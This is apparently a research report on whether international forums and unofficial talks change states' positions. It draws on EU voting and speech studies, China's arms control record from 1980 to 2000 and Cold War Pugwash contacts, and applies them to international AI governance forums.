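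They chose the EU partly because countries join it in stages, which helps to separate socialisation from reward. Applicants have the strongest reason to please the EU before they join, but their officials meet their EU counterparts much more often afterwards. If socialisation is at work, a country should move towards the EU most when it becomes a member (the first hypothesis) and only a little during accession (the second). If incentives are at work, it should move most during accession (the third) and drift back once it has secured its place (the fourth).

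The regressions compare each country with itself over time and remove whatever affected all countries in a given year, including yearly shifts that Bondanella's trend could miss. The first two columns below cover 162 countries and the last two cover 41 European ones. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Status | EU–Russia, world | EU–US, world | EU–Russia, Europe | EU–US, Europe |
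|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official applicant | 0.130* | 0.092* | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Candidate | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.178* |
| Member | 0.216* | 0.201* | 0.296* | 0.375* |

Membership has the largest estimate in every column. This effect is substantial, at between a third and a half of the typical error in the model's predictions. Among 27 member states, the longer a state had been a member, the further it had moved away from Russia and towards the EU, with no significant change on the American scale. Chelotti and colleagues reject the third and fourth hypotheses, and keep the second only because they found some movement before entry.

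The case against the third hypothesis is weaker than the table suggests. In the worldwide sample, the gap between member and applicant on the Russian scale is 0.086, which is not much larger than the standard error of each estimate, about 0.065. Countries also joined in different years, and regressions of this type can give misleading results when an effect keeps growing after entry, because they use early joiners as a comparison group for later ones. The fourth hypothesis is less plausible, because a government that had only been pretending would have had years to stop.

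The EU's 2004 enlargement is a harder test because eight of the ten countries that joined were formerly communist. In 1995 the Central and Eastern European countries had backed only 25.5 per cent of the EU foreign policy declarations they were invited to join. In early 2003 the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland signed a letter supporting the Bush administration on Iraq, and President Jacques Chirac of France called the region's stance "childish". Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, predicted that this "new Europe" would side with Washington. Once their membership was secure, these countries had an opportunity to do so.

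The speeches of all ten moved the other way, towards the EU on both scales, and stayed there. The new members talked less about their own security and neighbourhood and more about climate change, development aid and gender equality. Latvia's references to Russia shifted from the Soviet occupation to international law and the crisis in Georgia. The new members had taken up the EU's favourite topics in the late 1990s, but their gap with its six founders closed only after they joined.

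That timing favours socialisation, though not conclusively. The move towards the EU had begun around 1997, when the ten became candidates. Membership also gave them common laws and funds, and aid programmes of their own to report, so a foreign minister may talk about development because the country now has a development budget. The speeches are also public statements, the ladder's second rung, and don't show whether behaviour followed.

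Chelotti and colleagues chose the EU as the most likely place to find socialisation. It has more institutions than any other international organisation, and its foreign policy machinery includes thirty to forty working parties and monthly meetings of ministers. They reasoned that if no effect appeared there, nobody should expect one elsewhere. But finding an effect in the EU does not mean we should expect one in other organisations. They argue that the result may still apply elsewhere, because EU foreign policy relies on unanimity and lacks the binding powers of the single market. However, the decision rule is only one feature of the EU, and few other bodies bring the same diplomats together every week.

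### Who joins in the first place

Membership of an organisation depends on the choices of both the state and the organisation. Davis and Pratt (2018), in *The Forces of Attraction*, studied 157 states and 89 prominent economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They found that alliances, as well as trade and finance, mattered a great deal to which organisations a state joined. A state allied with an organisation's largest economy was more than 8 percentage points more likely to be a member, against a base rate of about 36 per cent. When they tracked the same state and organisation over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of members allied with the state raised its probability of membership by 7.3 percentage points.

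They also estimated that geopolitics better explained 48.2 per cent of membership decisions and economics 51.8 per cent. Turkey joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, in 1961 despite weak economic indicators, because its NATO allies wanted it in. Japan stayed out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Chinese initiative, despite its long commitment to development in Asia.

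Closeness of UN ideal points, one of their alternative measures of alignment, also predicted membership. Bearce and Bondanella treat similarity in UN voting as a result of shared membership, but in this study it is one of the causes. Influence probably runs both ways, so selection would badly bias a simple comparison of members with non-members.

The regressions only partly deal with this problem. They include a constant for each pair of states, which removes the effect of friendships that never change, and last year's score, which removes the similarity that two states have already reached. Neither removes the effect of a friendship that is still growing. For example, a new government might turn towards the West, join three Western organisations two years later, and spend the next decade bringing its votes into line with those of its new friends. Membership would come before similarity,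 as it would under socialisation, but the change of government would have caused both.

States sometimes change first and then join organisations that suit their new position. Davis and Pratt looked at states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in one year, as Cuba did after its revolution, and found that they tended to leave their former allies' organisations and join those of their new partners. Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations* (2006), found that states moving to democracy between 1965 and 2000 tended to join organisations made up of democracies, and that joining made a later return to autocracy less likely. A state can therefore choose an organisation because of changes already under way and also be influenced by membership.

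Individual officials also self-select. Liesbet Hooghe surveyed senior European Commission officials in 1996 and 2002 and found that many supported European norms, but more because of their national backgrounds than their time in the Commission. Her result is the closest to a null finding from the setting where socialisation was most likely.

If states are admitted to an organisation because they are allies, as Turkey was, some will join with no special inclination to follow the rules. Their later compliance is then harder to dismiss with the common complaint that international agreements admit only states that would have complied anyway. The effect of alliances on membership was also smallest in organisations open to every state, which have little power to exclude anyone. Convergence among members of an open organisation would therefore be more credible evidence of influence than convergence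 in a selective one.

### From the EU to AI forums

AI forums differ from the organisations in these studies in ways that mostly suggest weaker effects. With few exceptions, the datasets cover organisations that states founded by treaty. For *Analyzing International Organizations*, Roger and Rowan (2020) assembled membership records for 217 informal bodies, which states set up without a binding agreement, and found that such bodies made up about a third of all international organisations by 2005. They then reran three well-known studies, including Brian Greenhill's work on whether states treat their citizens better after sharing organisations with governments that respect human rights. The results depended on which kind of organisation they counted, so findings about treaty bodies may not hold for informal ones.

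The International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the AI summits are informal in this sense. Informality might help if privacy makes persuasion easier. An informal body can still have a permanent staff and a dozen working groups. Bearce and Bondanella's study found no effect for organisations without such structure, and a yearly summit with a rotating host has very little of it.

Bondanella's estimate implies that a new forum with ten working groups would eventually raise S between two members by about 0.002, equivalent to one abstention becoming a yes in every 450 votes. This extrapolates a long way from an average for the 1970s and 1980s, and a forum devoted to one subject could have a much larger effect on that subject than on UN voting as a whole. Still, nothing in these studies suggests that a few meetings a year will change a holdout's position. The studies measure gradual drift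 in general outlook, whereas a holdout usually objects to a particular rule that it thinks would harm its interests.

Elected members of the UN Security Council spend two years in constant meetings with the great powers. Chelotti and colleagues included Council membership as a control and found no significant shift in those countries' speeches on either scale. This is only suggestive evidence about short periods of intense contact, because the influences of Russia, the United States and the Council's European members might have cancelled out.

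The finding about unequal power suggests that a forum would do little to bring the United States and a small state closer together through socialisation. Inequality is less of an obstacle between the two largest AI powers, which are more evenly matched. The finding is weaker evidence on whether either could be persuaded despite their rivalry, because pairs of rival great powers make up a tiny fraction of the 145,888 observations.

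A direct test is not yet possible. The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons only since 2023, which is too short a record for a reliable score, and most AI safety commitments never come to a vote there. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026, so a study using Bondanella's five-year delay could not measure its effect before 2031.

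## China in arms control forums, 1980 to 2000

Averages over thousands of pairs of states are a poor guide to how one reluctant great power would behave. The best-documented case is China, which joined a series of security forums after Mao Zedong's death in 1976. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) asked why Chinese officials accepted limits on their own armed forces, concentrating on cases where he judged that nobody had paid or threatened them to do so. China is a harder test of whether dialogue changes positions than the European Union, because its officials had inherited a view of foreign policy centred on power from the Mao years and could expect their country to become America's main rival.

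Johnston's evidence includes more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with foreigners who had dealt with them. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of the book, notes that the interviews were all anonymous and took place between 1996 and 2001, and that Johnston concedes how far secrecy limits research on Chinese security policy. The interviews began sixteen years after China entered the earliest of the four forums he studied, so his account of the 1980s depends partly on old memories.

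| Forum | China at the start | Contact | What China did | Mechanism Johnston credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva | Denounced the main arms treaties | Sessions every year from 1980 | Built a specialist staff and submitted technical papers | Mimicking |
| Test ban talks, held within that conference | Was still testing and wanted exceptions | January 1994 to August 1996, with weekly meetings of the five nuclear powers | Stopped testing and signed in 1996 | Social influence |
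| Landmine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Its army wanted to go on selling its mines | Three rounds of a review conference, September 1995 to May 1996 | Accepted stricter design rules | Social influence |
| ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue for Asia and the Pacific | Distrusted multilateral security talks and military openness | Ministers yearly from 1994, officials in between | Published defence papers and co-hosted meetings | Persuasion |

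### New offices and new habits

In Geneva, Chinese diplomats at first copied what other delegations did. Johnston's *Social States*, as reviewed by Ambrosetti (2010), describes how they then learned to write working papers and to argue on technical grounds instead of making speeches. This required specialists, and the negotiations were so fast and complex that few people outside a small group in the Foreign Ministry could do the work. The group came to coordinate the other ministries, despite resistance from the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry gave arms control its own department, with four divisions, while the government was cutting staff elsewhere.

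That is good evidence that taking part changed China's state institutions, but there is weaker evidence that it changed the state's aims. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, record that in the early 1980s China offered to consider talks on its own arsenal once the superpowers had halved theirs. By 1988, eight years after joining the conference, it was asking for "drastic" cuts first, without giving a figure. The army was also building up its own expertise. Hsu (1999) expected the military reorganisation then under way to produce a single arms control body representing all the armed forces, so the diplomats' success may have helped their opponents in the military to organise.

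The landmine case resembles the test ban on a smaller scale. The revised rules of 1996 required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and restricted mines that stay live indefinitely. The burden fell on the Chinese army, while the diplomats looked for compromises that would spare China condemnation. The compromise was generous, since governments could postpone the main technical requirements for nine years, and China did so when it ratified in 1998.

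Johnston's boldest claim is that cooperating in the ASEAN Regional Forum persuaded Chinese officials that regional security need not be a contest. Ambrosetti doubts this. Johnston's argument relies on official statements and media coverage, which are poor evidence of sincere belief, and China also had a clear strategic reason to cultivate a regional body in which it could resist American pressure.

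China's defence white papers, which Gill and Medeiros trace in detail, look more like a result of social influence than of persuasion. In August 1995 the ministers of the ASEAN Regional Forum called for members to issue defence policy statements, and about three months later China published its first paper on arms control. Most of its contents were already public, but foreign governments praised it more warmly than Chinese officials had expected, and many Chinese diplomats then pressed for a fuller version. The army led the drafting of the second paper, which came out in July 1998, timed for the forum's meeting in Manila. The praise gave officials a reason to publish again whether or not they had come to believe in openness. In the same period China stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register, in protest at the United States listing American arms sales to Taiwan there.

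### The test ban decision

When the test ban talks opened in January 1994, China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had not paused testing. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation that followed the talks, Chinese negotiators proposed that the treaty allow nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, under licence and inspection. Most non-nuclear states wanted no exceptions. After a year, the draft contained more than a thousand pairs of brackets, each marking disputed wording.

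France resumed testing in September 1995, so China was no longer the only country testing, but France stopped for good in January 1996. In early June China announced that it would carry out one more test and then stop. Soon afterwards its negotiators dropped their main objections. They accepted a ban on civilian explosions in return for a clause that lets states reopen the question ten years after the treaty takes effect. China tested for the last time on 29 July and declared a moratorium the same day. It signed the treaty on 24 September, and CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, lists it as the second country to do so.

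When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it gave up nuclear testing, which its experts valued. It had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand and had a well-funded programme for maintaining its warheads without testing. Chinese weapons scientists feared that American missile defences would widen the gap. Sha Zukang, China's disarmament ambassador, had also wanted every nuclear power to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but the treaty did not include that promise.

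### Hoops and a possible smoking gun

Johnston argues that China would not have stopped nuclear testing and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 if it had not cared about its standing among other states.

China's own security establishment saw the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a sacrifice. Army officers and weapons scientists argued that China was "not technically ready", and the Carnegie Endowment reports that the army supplied technical evidence that the treaty was against China's security interests. China's rush to test before signing also suggests that they saw it this way. Gill and Medeiros count six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, when China's average rate since 1964 would have produced about three.

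To explain China's decision, the pressure must also have come before it. On 5 October 1993, three months before negotiations began, China promised to help conclude a test ban treaty by 1996. Gill and Medeiros infer that its leaders had agreed in principle by then or earlier. The other nuclear powers had stopped testing between 1990 and 1992, so concern for China's standing could have influenced that decision, but the two and a half years of talks in Geneva came too late to do so. The talks could still have changed the terms. Gill and Medeiros think the leaders may at first have expected to go on testing until the treaty took legal effect, or under cover of civilian explosions. By the summer of 1996 they had given up both options.

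If criticism helped persuade China to accept the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, it should have come from people whose opinion China valued, and it should have grown before China changed its position. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, near the Lop Nor test site, lodged formal protests, and demonstrators gathered at Chinese embassies. President Jiang Zemin publicly acknowledged their concerns in July 1996. The government described its testing moratorium as partly a response to "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". China had long presented itself as the nuclear power that spoke for the developing world, and refusing the treaty would have left it among very few countries. *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that 158 countries voted for the text at the UN and only India, Bhutan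 and Libya voted against it.

Finally, if concern for its standing influenced China's decision, officials should have made that argument in private. Gill and Medeiros learned from interviews that the Foreign Ministry told the leadership that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that Sha made the ministry's case to military leaders. The leadership accepted this argument and overruled the military's advice to continue testing. This is the closest the public record comes to direct proof that standing influenced the decision.

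But this evidence is testimony, some of it collected in Beijing in 1997, about an argument that the diplomats had won. Suppose a researcher gives Johnston's claim a probability of 0.5 before hearing the testimony. Officials might give such an account with a probability of 0.8 if concern for China's standing had decided the matter, and 0.3 if the leaders had only been waiting for the test series to finish. The testimony then raises the probability of Johnston's claim to 0.73. Minutes of the leaders' own discussion that supported the claim would raise it to 0.95, using the likelihood ratio of 20 from the earlier invented example, but nobody has published any. The ministry also told the leaders that signing would help China's economic development and encourage American and Russian disarmament. Gill and Medeiros stress that officials justified the decision by national interest, with no sign of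 a new cooperative outlook.

### Data, money and American pressure

China may have finished the tests it needed. In the Cox Report of 1999, a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China's government replied that it had mastered the neutron bomb and small warheads by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. Both accounts suggest that China had a capable arsenal before it signed the test ban treaty, and it made its concessions of June 1996 just as its test series was ending. However, the army was still recommending more tests. The two explanations are compatible, since concern for its international standing accounts for China stopping when its weapons experts wanted to continue, while the test series explains the timing, in 1996 instead of 1994.

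A reduced military need explains less of the change in China's position, because Chinese strategists saw the need growing in response to American missile defences. Chinese officials did say that they already had an effective force for self-defence, and a country that promises never to strike first can manage with fewer weapons.

Japan put financial pressure on China by suspending grant aid after China's nuclear test in May 1995, and some analysts thought that China cancelled a test that autumn as a result. China then tested twice in 1996 with the grants still frozen. Japan considered withholding its much larger loans after the July test but did not, and later that year the two governments began negotiating a package worth about $5.3 billion. The threat to the loans may have mattered, so Johnston's claim that China acted without side payments is slightly overstated.

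Signing the treaty also committed China to less than it appeared to. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report for Stanford's CISAC by Zou Yunhua, an army officer on the Chinese delegation, describes two issues on which China held firm to the end. It wanted protection against abusive inspections, and it wanted the treaty to take legal effect only once every state able to test had joined, including India. India refused, so China could sign knowing that the treaty might never bind it. The signature is therefore weak evidence of sacrifice. The moratorium is much better evidence, because no treaty yet required it.

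Ambrosetti mainly objects that Johnston separates reputation from power too sharply. He argues that officials can turn a good reputation into loans, investment and influence, and that strong states can organise the disapproval others feel. Johnston included China's missile launches towards Taiwan when assessing what it stood to gain from Washington. Ambrosetti replies that the launches may have served other parts of the government or a domestic audience, and so may be weak evidence of why the diplomats signed. His point about reputation is persuasive, since the Foreign Ministry itself linked image to economic growth. His point about organised disapproval fits this case less well, because the protests of three small Central Asian states are hard to trace to American power.

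American pressure was plainly a factor in China's dealings with Iran. For a decade Washington tried to stop Chinese arms sales to Iran, using trade restrictions, the threat of sanctions and offers of nuclear technology. In 1988 China promised to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles in return for access to advanced technology, then helped Iran build its own version. In 1997 it gave written assurances that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, which cleared the way for a dormant US–China nuclear agreement to take effect. Gill and Medeiros regard this as the most effective use of American leverage, although Chinese officials later called one reactor sale "suspended" while Washington called it cancelled.

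China's record on the test ban and on technical help to Iran is not enough to show that governments keep public promises more reliably than promises made in exchange for a rival's concessions. China may have kept the test ban promise because it was easier to check. Seismographs can detect most nuclear explosions, but few instruments can detect an engineer giving advice in Tehran. No exporters stood to lose money every year from the test ban, either.

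### What lasted

China has not acknowledged a nuclear test since July 1996, and it has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, presented the thirtieth anniversary of China's testing moratorium as proof of restraint and reliability. American officials now dispute that record. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington had been holding confidential talks with Beijing about China's fast-growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) described an American experiment meant to help detect muffled underground tests of the kind China allegedly conducts.

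Inspectors cannot check the accusation that China has tested nuclear weapons in secret because, as CAPSS points out, the test ban treaty's inspection rules do not apply until the treaty takes effect. China's insistence in 1996 on a demanding condition for entry into force, which other nuclear powers also wanted, helps to explain why it has not. The accusation also matters for Johnston's theory. Leaders who had been persuaded that testing was wrong would not test in secret, but leaders who had stopped to avoid disapproval might. Proof of secret tests would therefore be consistent with social influence and would be strong evidence against a deeper change of mind.

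China's specialist staff and its habit of attending the forums lasted longest. China never limited the size of its arsenal, and it had not promised to in any of these forums. It also stayed out of the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which banned all anti-personnel mines, and foreign criticism of its human rights record had little effect. Johnston discusses both as cases where social pressure failed.

### Did engagement fail?

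These cases became evidence in a larger debate over engagement with China. By 2018 many American officials and scholars, Republican and Democratic, held that decades of engagement had failed because China had neither accepted the international order nor become more liberal. Johnston (2019) replied in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* that there is no single order for China to accept or reject. He finds China strongly supportive of the UN and of state sovereignty, moderately supportive of the trade rules, and opposed to international norms on political rights. Bailey and his colleagues' estimates of countries' positions, based on UN votes, place most member states closer to China than to the United States in 2015.

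Johnston then reviews the six areas in which President Clinton said in 1997 that engagement would draw China in: security partnerships, trade, arms control, action against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. He sees greater Chinese support than in 1997 in the first five, but no improvement in human rights and serious regression under Xi Jinping. He adds that American officials had rarely promised democracy, although he quotes Clinton calling the growth of liberty in China "inevitable".

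Johnston's account is useful evidence against the claim that nothing changed, but it doesn't show that dialogue caused the change. Engagement combined meetings with market access, technology and membership of the World Trade Organization, and he says only that it "has been associated with" greater Chinese support. He also suggests that if China had been shut out of markets and institutions, it might have armed faster and helped North Korea and Iran develop nuclear weapons. His opponents' alternative, in which America prepared earlier, is equally plausible, and neither side offers a way to choose between the two scenarios.

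The political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace argue that whether China gives way on an issue depends on how central the issue is to the Communist Party's survival and how divided domestic interests are. In their view, the party's survival rests on nationalism, economic growth and public safety. The more central the issue, the less room leaders have to concede and the more likely foreign pressure is to backfire. China thus moved from opposing UN peacekeeping in the 1970s to contributing actively in the 2000s, but it has not yielded on Taiwan or control of the internet. Weiss's later book, *What China Wants*, extends this argument, presenting nationalism as a constraint on China's leaders as much as a source of strength.

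The arms control record fits this pattern fairly well. Few Chinese citizens were watching the test ban talks and the government was divided, so diplomats could win the internal debate. China left the arms register over Taiwan, although reporting was a very small burden. The framework is less useful for prediction, because nuclear weapons are also a symbol of national strength. In 1993, an analyst could reasonably have classed testing as central and expected China to refuse a ban. AI poses the same difficulty, because one safety rule may concern the party's control of information and another only its wish to prevent accidents.

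## How ideas pass from unofficial talks to officials

The academics, retired officers and former ministers who attend unofficial talks can rarely put their case directly to national leaders, as the Foreign Ministry could when China's leaders debated the test ban. What they learn affects policy only if it reaches the officials who decide. Scholars of unofficial diplomacy call this process transfer.

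John Burton, who ran workshops for adversaries in the 1960s, thought ideas would reach officials without planning, because his participants were close to their leaders and the solutions would be obvious. Carson (2012) recounts in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* that practitioners gave up that assumption about a decade later. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, argued that a meeting must first change what its participants think, and that the participants must then affect policy. Researchers have studied the second step much less than the first.

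### What participants carry, and to whom

| What a participant takes home | Example | Where a researcher might find it later |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | Decoys can defeat a missile defence cheaply | The same reasoning in a speech or an internal memo |
| A draft | A text for an agreement | Matching wording in the official version |
| A contact | A trusted colleague in the other capital | Letters and visits before an official meeting |
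| A reading of the other side | Which American weapons most alarm Beijing | Briefing papers, which usually stay secret |

Ideas are easiest to trace when they pass to officials in drafts. In early 1993, Israeli academics and people close to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began meeting unofficially in Norway. Israeli officials joined them that spring, and the two sides signed the Oslo agreement in September. The ideas clearly reached officials, because the unofficial talks became the official ones. But senior people in Israel's foreign ministry knew about the meetings early on and wanted them to succeed, and few organisers of unofficial talks can count on that support.

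Choosing participants involves a trade-off that scholars call the autonomy dilemma. People close to a government can reach it, but they are more likely to repeat its line and resist new ideas. People further away think more freely but can reach fewer officials. For *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (2012), Çuhadar and Dayton compiled a list of 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives from 1992 to 2004, and interviewed or held workshops with 39 of the people who ran such projects. These organisers relied mainly on inviting influential participants. Some also sent papers to decision makers, brought in foreigners with leverage, gave the group a standing advisory role, or lobbied. Most had only a vague idea of how their participants would change anything at home, and showed little interest in learning how officials reached decisions. For the ideas to have influence, somebody also had to keep pushing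 them after the meeting, and the official negotiators had to be open to outside information.

Officials are usually most open to ideas when they are already negotiating. Between the Oslo agreement and the Palestinian uprising of 2000, 28 of the initiatives aimed to produce proposals for a settlement. After the uprising, only nine did, while the number aimed at better relations between the two peoples stayed at 14. Organisers seem to have supplied political proposals when governments wanted them. If so, unofficial work and official movement will tend to occur together even where the unofficial work contributes little, so timing is poor evidence of influence.

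### What deniability hides

Officials are willing to take part because the talks are deniable. A serving officer can attend in a private capacity, suggest a concession and later disown it. A ministry can test an idea without revealing its interest to the public.

The resulting lack of records weakens the hoop test, and is probably worst when an idea does reach officials. An official who adopts an idea from a meeting with the adversary has good reason to present it as his own, because naming the source would help his rivals at home. Some meetings also leave no agreed text to compare with later policy. Pugwash (2019) reported that nobody tried to reach consensus at an arms control meeting it held in Shanghai. Participants suggested, among other things, that the five recognised nuclear powers issue a joint statement reaffirming that they would not test. If those governments ever issue one, the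 Shanghai meeting will be one of many possible sources of the idea.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has documented the influence of unofficial contacts on Soviet policy, told an interviewer in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than he had hoped, according to notes published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

### Soviet scientists, test limits and missile defence

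The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both Cold War blocs first met in 1957, are the usual example of unofficial talks that worked. One of their ideas about nuclear testing reached officials unusually quickly.

The United States would not sign a complete test ban without inspections on Soviet soil, because seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, later called "black boxes". In December the Soviet government officially offered to accept three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also offered two or three inspections a year. He believed, partly because of private conversations between American and Soviet representatives, that the United States would accept about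 that number. It wanted more than twice as many, and Khrushchev complained that the Americans had misled him. The treaty that the two governments and Britain signed in August 1963 still allowed underground tests and did not use black boxes.

The idea about missile defence took much longer to reach officials and mattered more. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told their Soviet colleagues in one set of conversations in 1964 that defences would not work against a determined adversary. The reasoning was partly economic. If a defender must fire two interceptors at each incoming warhead, and an interceptor costs as much as a warhead, the attacker can offset every dollar spent on defence with fifty cents of extra warheads. Both sides then end up with larger arsenals and no more safety.

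The Soviet position had not changed three years later, when Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made much the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's own people could be dangerous. The Soviet government agreed in mid-1968 to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles, and talks opened in November 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 restricted each country to two defensive sites.

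Two documents tie the scientists to this change. The physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash for the Soviet Academy of Sciences in a draft memorandum of 24 September 1972, quoted in Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023). He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He also wrote that participants could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with these problems. This remark is more useful because it shows that a channel to officials existed, which any claim of transfer requires. The list of treaties is weaker evidence because Millionshchikov was a leading figure in Soviet Pugwash, reporting on its achievements to the institution that supported it.

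After President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", in March 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes the letter, in which they recalled that American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. People rarely admit that they took an argument from the other side. However, the committee was writing about fifteen years later, and it had a motive to credit the Americans, since it wanted American scientists to oppose Reagan's programme.

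Interests that had nothing to do with Pugwash could also have produced the ABM Treaty. By 1969 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so it could accept limits without locking in inferiority. Washington had announced its own defensive system in September 1967, and Moscow faced an expensive race against a richer country with better electronics. Evangelista himself lists parity and the cost of the arms race among the factors that favoured restraint. Pugwash's influence is also harder to isolate because the Soviet leadership heard the argument through an official channel, from McNamara at Glassboro. And Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet weapons designer outside the Pugwash circle, wrote to the party leadership in July 1967 urging it to take up the American proposal for mutual limits.

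The scientists probably still influenced how the Soviet side understood its interests. An official who thinks defence is harmless will see a limit on it as a loss, even when the other side is about to build a better system. Soviet physicists who had spent years on the American argument could explain to officials why a limit might be a gain. But the record contains no evidence that Moscow would have refused the treaty without them, and the American deployment explains the timing better than a conversation in 1964.

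Many of the American experts became officials themselves. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a small group of American strategists had worked out the theory of arms control and then spread it through government and abroad. Around 1960, participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar on the subject included Jerome Wiesner and McGeorge Bundy, who joined Kennedy's White House in 1961, and Henry Kissinger, who later negotiated the 1972 agreements for Nixon. Evangelista thinks Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership because they were respected, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention.

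### The 1980s

Soviet scientists used their channel to the leadership again after Reagan's announcement. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* reports that the physicist Roald Sagdeev led studies for the Soviet scientists' committee that advised against copying Star Wars and recommended much cheaper countermeasures. The Soviet government never built an equivalent. But around 1980, three years before Reagan's speech, a review for the party's Central Committee had rejected a Soviet proposal for orbiting interceptors as too costly and vulnerable. Evgenii Velikhov, who later founded the scientists' committee, took part in that review. This looks like a selection effect, since the experts most open to the American scientists' view already held it.

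Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists brought a newer argument to Moscow in April 1985. Soviet negotiators were refusing to cut offensive missiles unless Washington gave up Star Wars. Stone told them to make the cuts first, because once cuts were under way, Americans would see no reason to pay for the defence. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev still insisted on linking the two. In February 1987 he dropped the link for medium-range missiles, about two weeks after Sakharov had publicly argued in Moscow for separating the issues. In December the two governments signed a treaty eliminating those missiles. Gorbachev's decision closely matches Stone's advice, but by then Congress was cutting Reagan's requests for the programme, and Gorbachev could have reached the same conclusion from American newspapers.

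Evidence about inspections is stronger, because people outside government changed what was done in practice. In July 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, installed seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet state had long treated inspection as a cover for spying, but Gorbachev had accepted on-site checks in principle that January. The scientists therefore did not have to persuade him, but they showed that monitoring could work before the governments had agreed on any.

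Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* concludes from Russian archives and interviews that such activists and scientists at times played a crucial role in steering Moscow towards moderate policies, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. The book disputes the common view, as its publisher summarises it, that they had hardly any influence and that Reagan's government ended the Cold War on its own. The scientists had most success when Soviet leaders were already looking for a way out of an expensive commitment.

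### Comparing many cases

Studies of cases where ideas reached officials cannot show how often unofficial talks fail. Ronald Fisher's 2005 comparison of nine conflicts found that unofficial workshops often helped the wider peace effort, but its purpose was to analyse successful cases. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) compares five more cases, also chosen for their success.

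In *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, Böhmelt (2010) ran the first large statistical comparison of official and unofficial mediation, in which an outsider helps the parties to a conflict reach a settlement. He found that official mediators tended to be more effective than unofficial ones because they had more leverage and resources, but that the two working together could do better than either alone.

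Conflicts that attract a mediator differ from those that do not, so Böhmelt used a selection estimator. A simple version has two steps. The researcher first estimates how likely each conflict was to get a mediator and expresses this as a score, z. The second step explains success among the mediated conflicts:

success = a + b × type of mediator + c × λ + controls, where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. A conflict with a 50 per cent chance of mediation has z = 0 and λ = 0.80, while one with a 93 per cent chance has z = 1.5 and λ = 0.14. Including λ corrects for unmeasured features that affect both a conflict's chance of attracting a mediator and how easy it is to settle.

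The correction accounts for which conflicts get a mediator, but there may still be bias in which type of mediator they get. *Intervention without leverage* offers two explanations for why so many mediators are weak. Great powers may prefer weak mediators, or the parties may be hedging because they suspect that one side is using the talks for ends other than peace. If weak mediators get the insincere cases, they will fail more often however skilled they are, and official mediators will seem more effective than they are. Böhmelt's result also concerns conflicts settled with an outsider's help, so it applies only indirectly to two great powers whose experts meet without a mediator. Still, the finding that unofficial work does better alongside official work fits the Cold War cases.

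Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, examined four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. All relied mainly on influential participants. The initiatives affected the process of negotiation, through what participants learned and later used, more than its outcome. Çuhadar found one successful transfer to an outcome, which occurred when the organisers carried out their transfer strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and the political will existed. With one success in four initiatives, the study cannot show which of these conditions was necessary.

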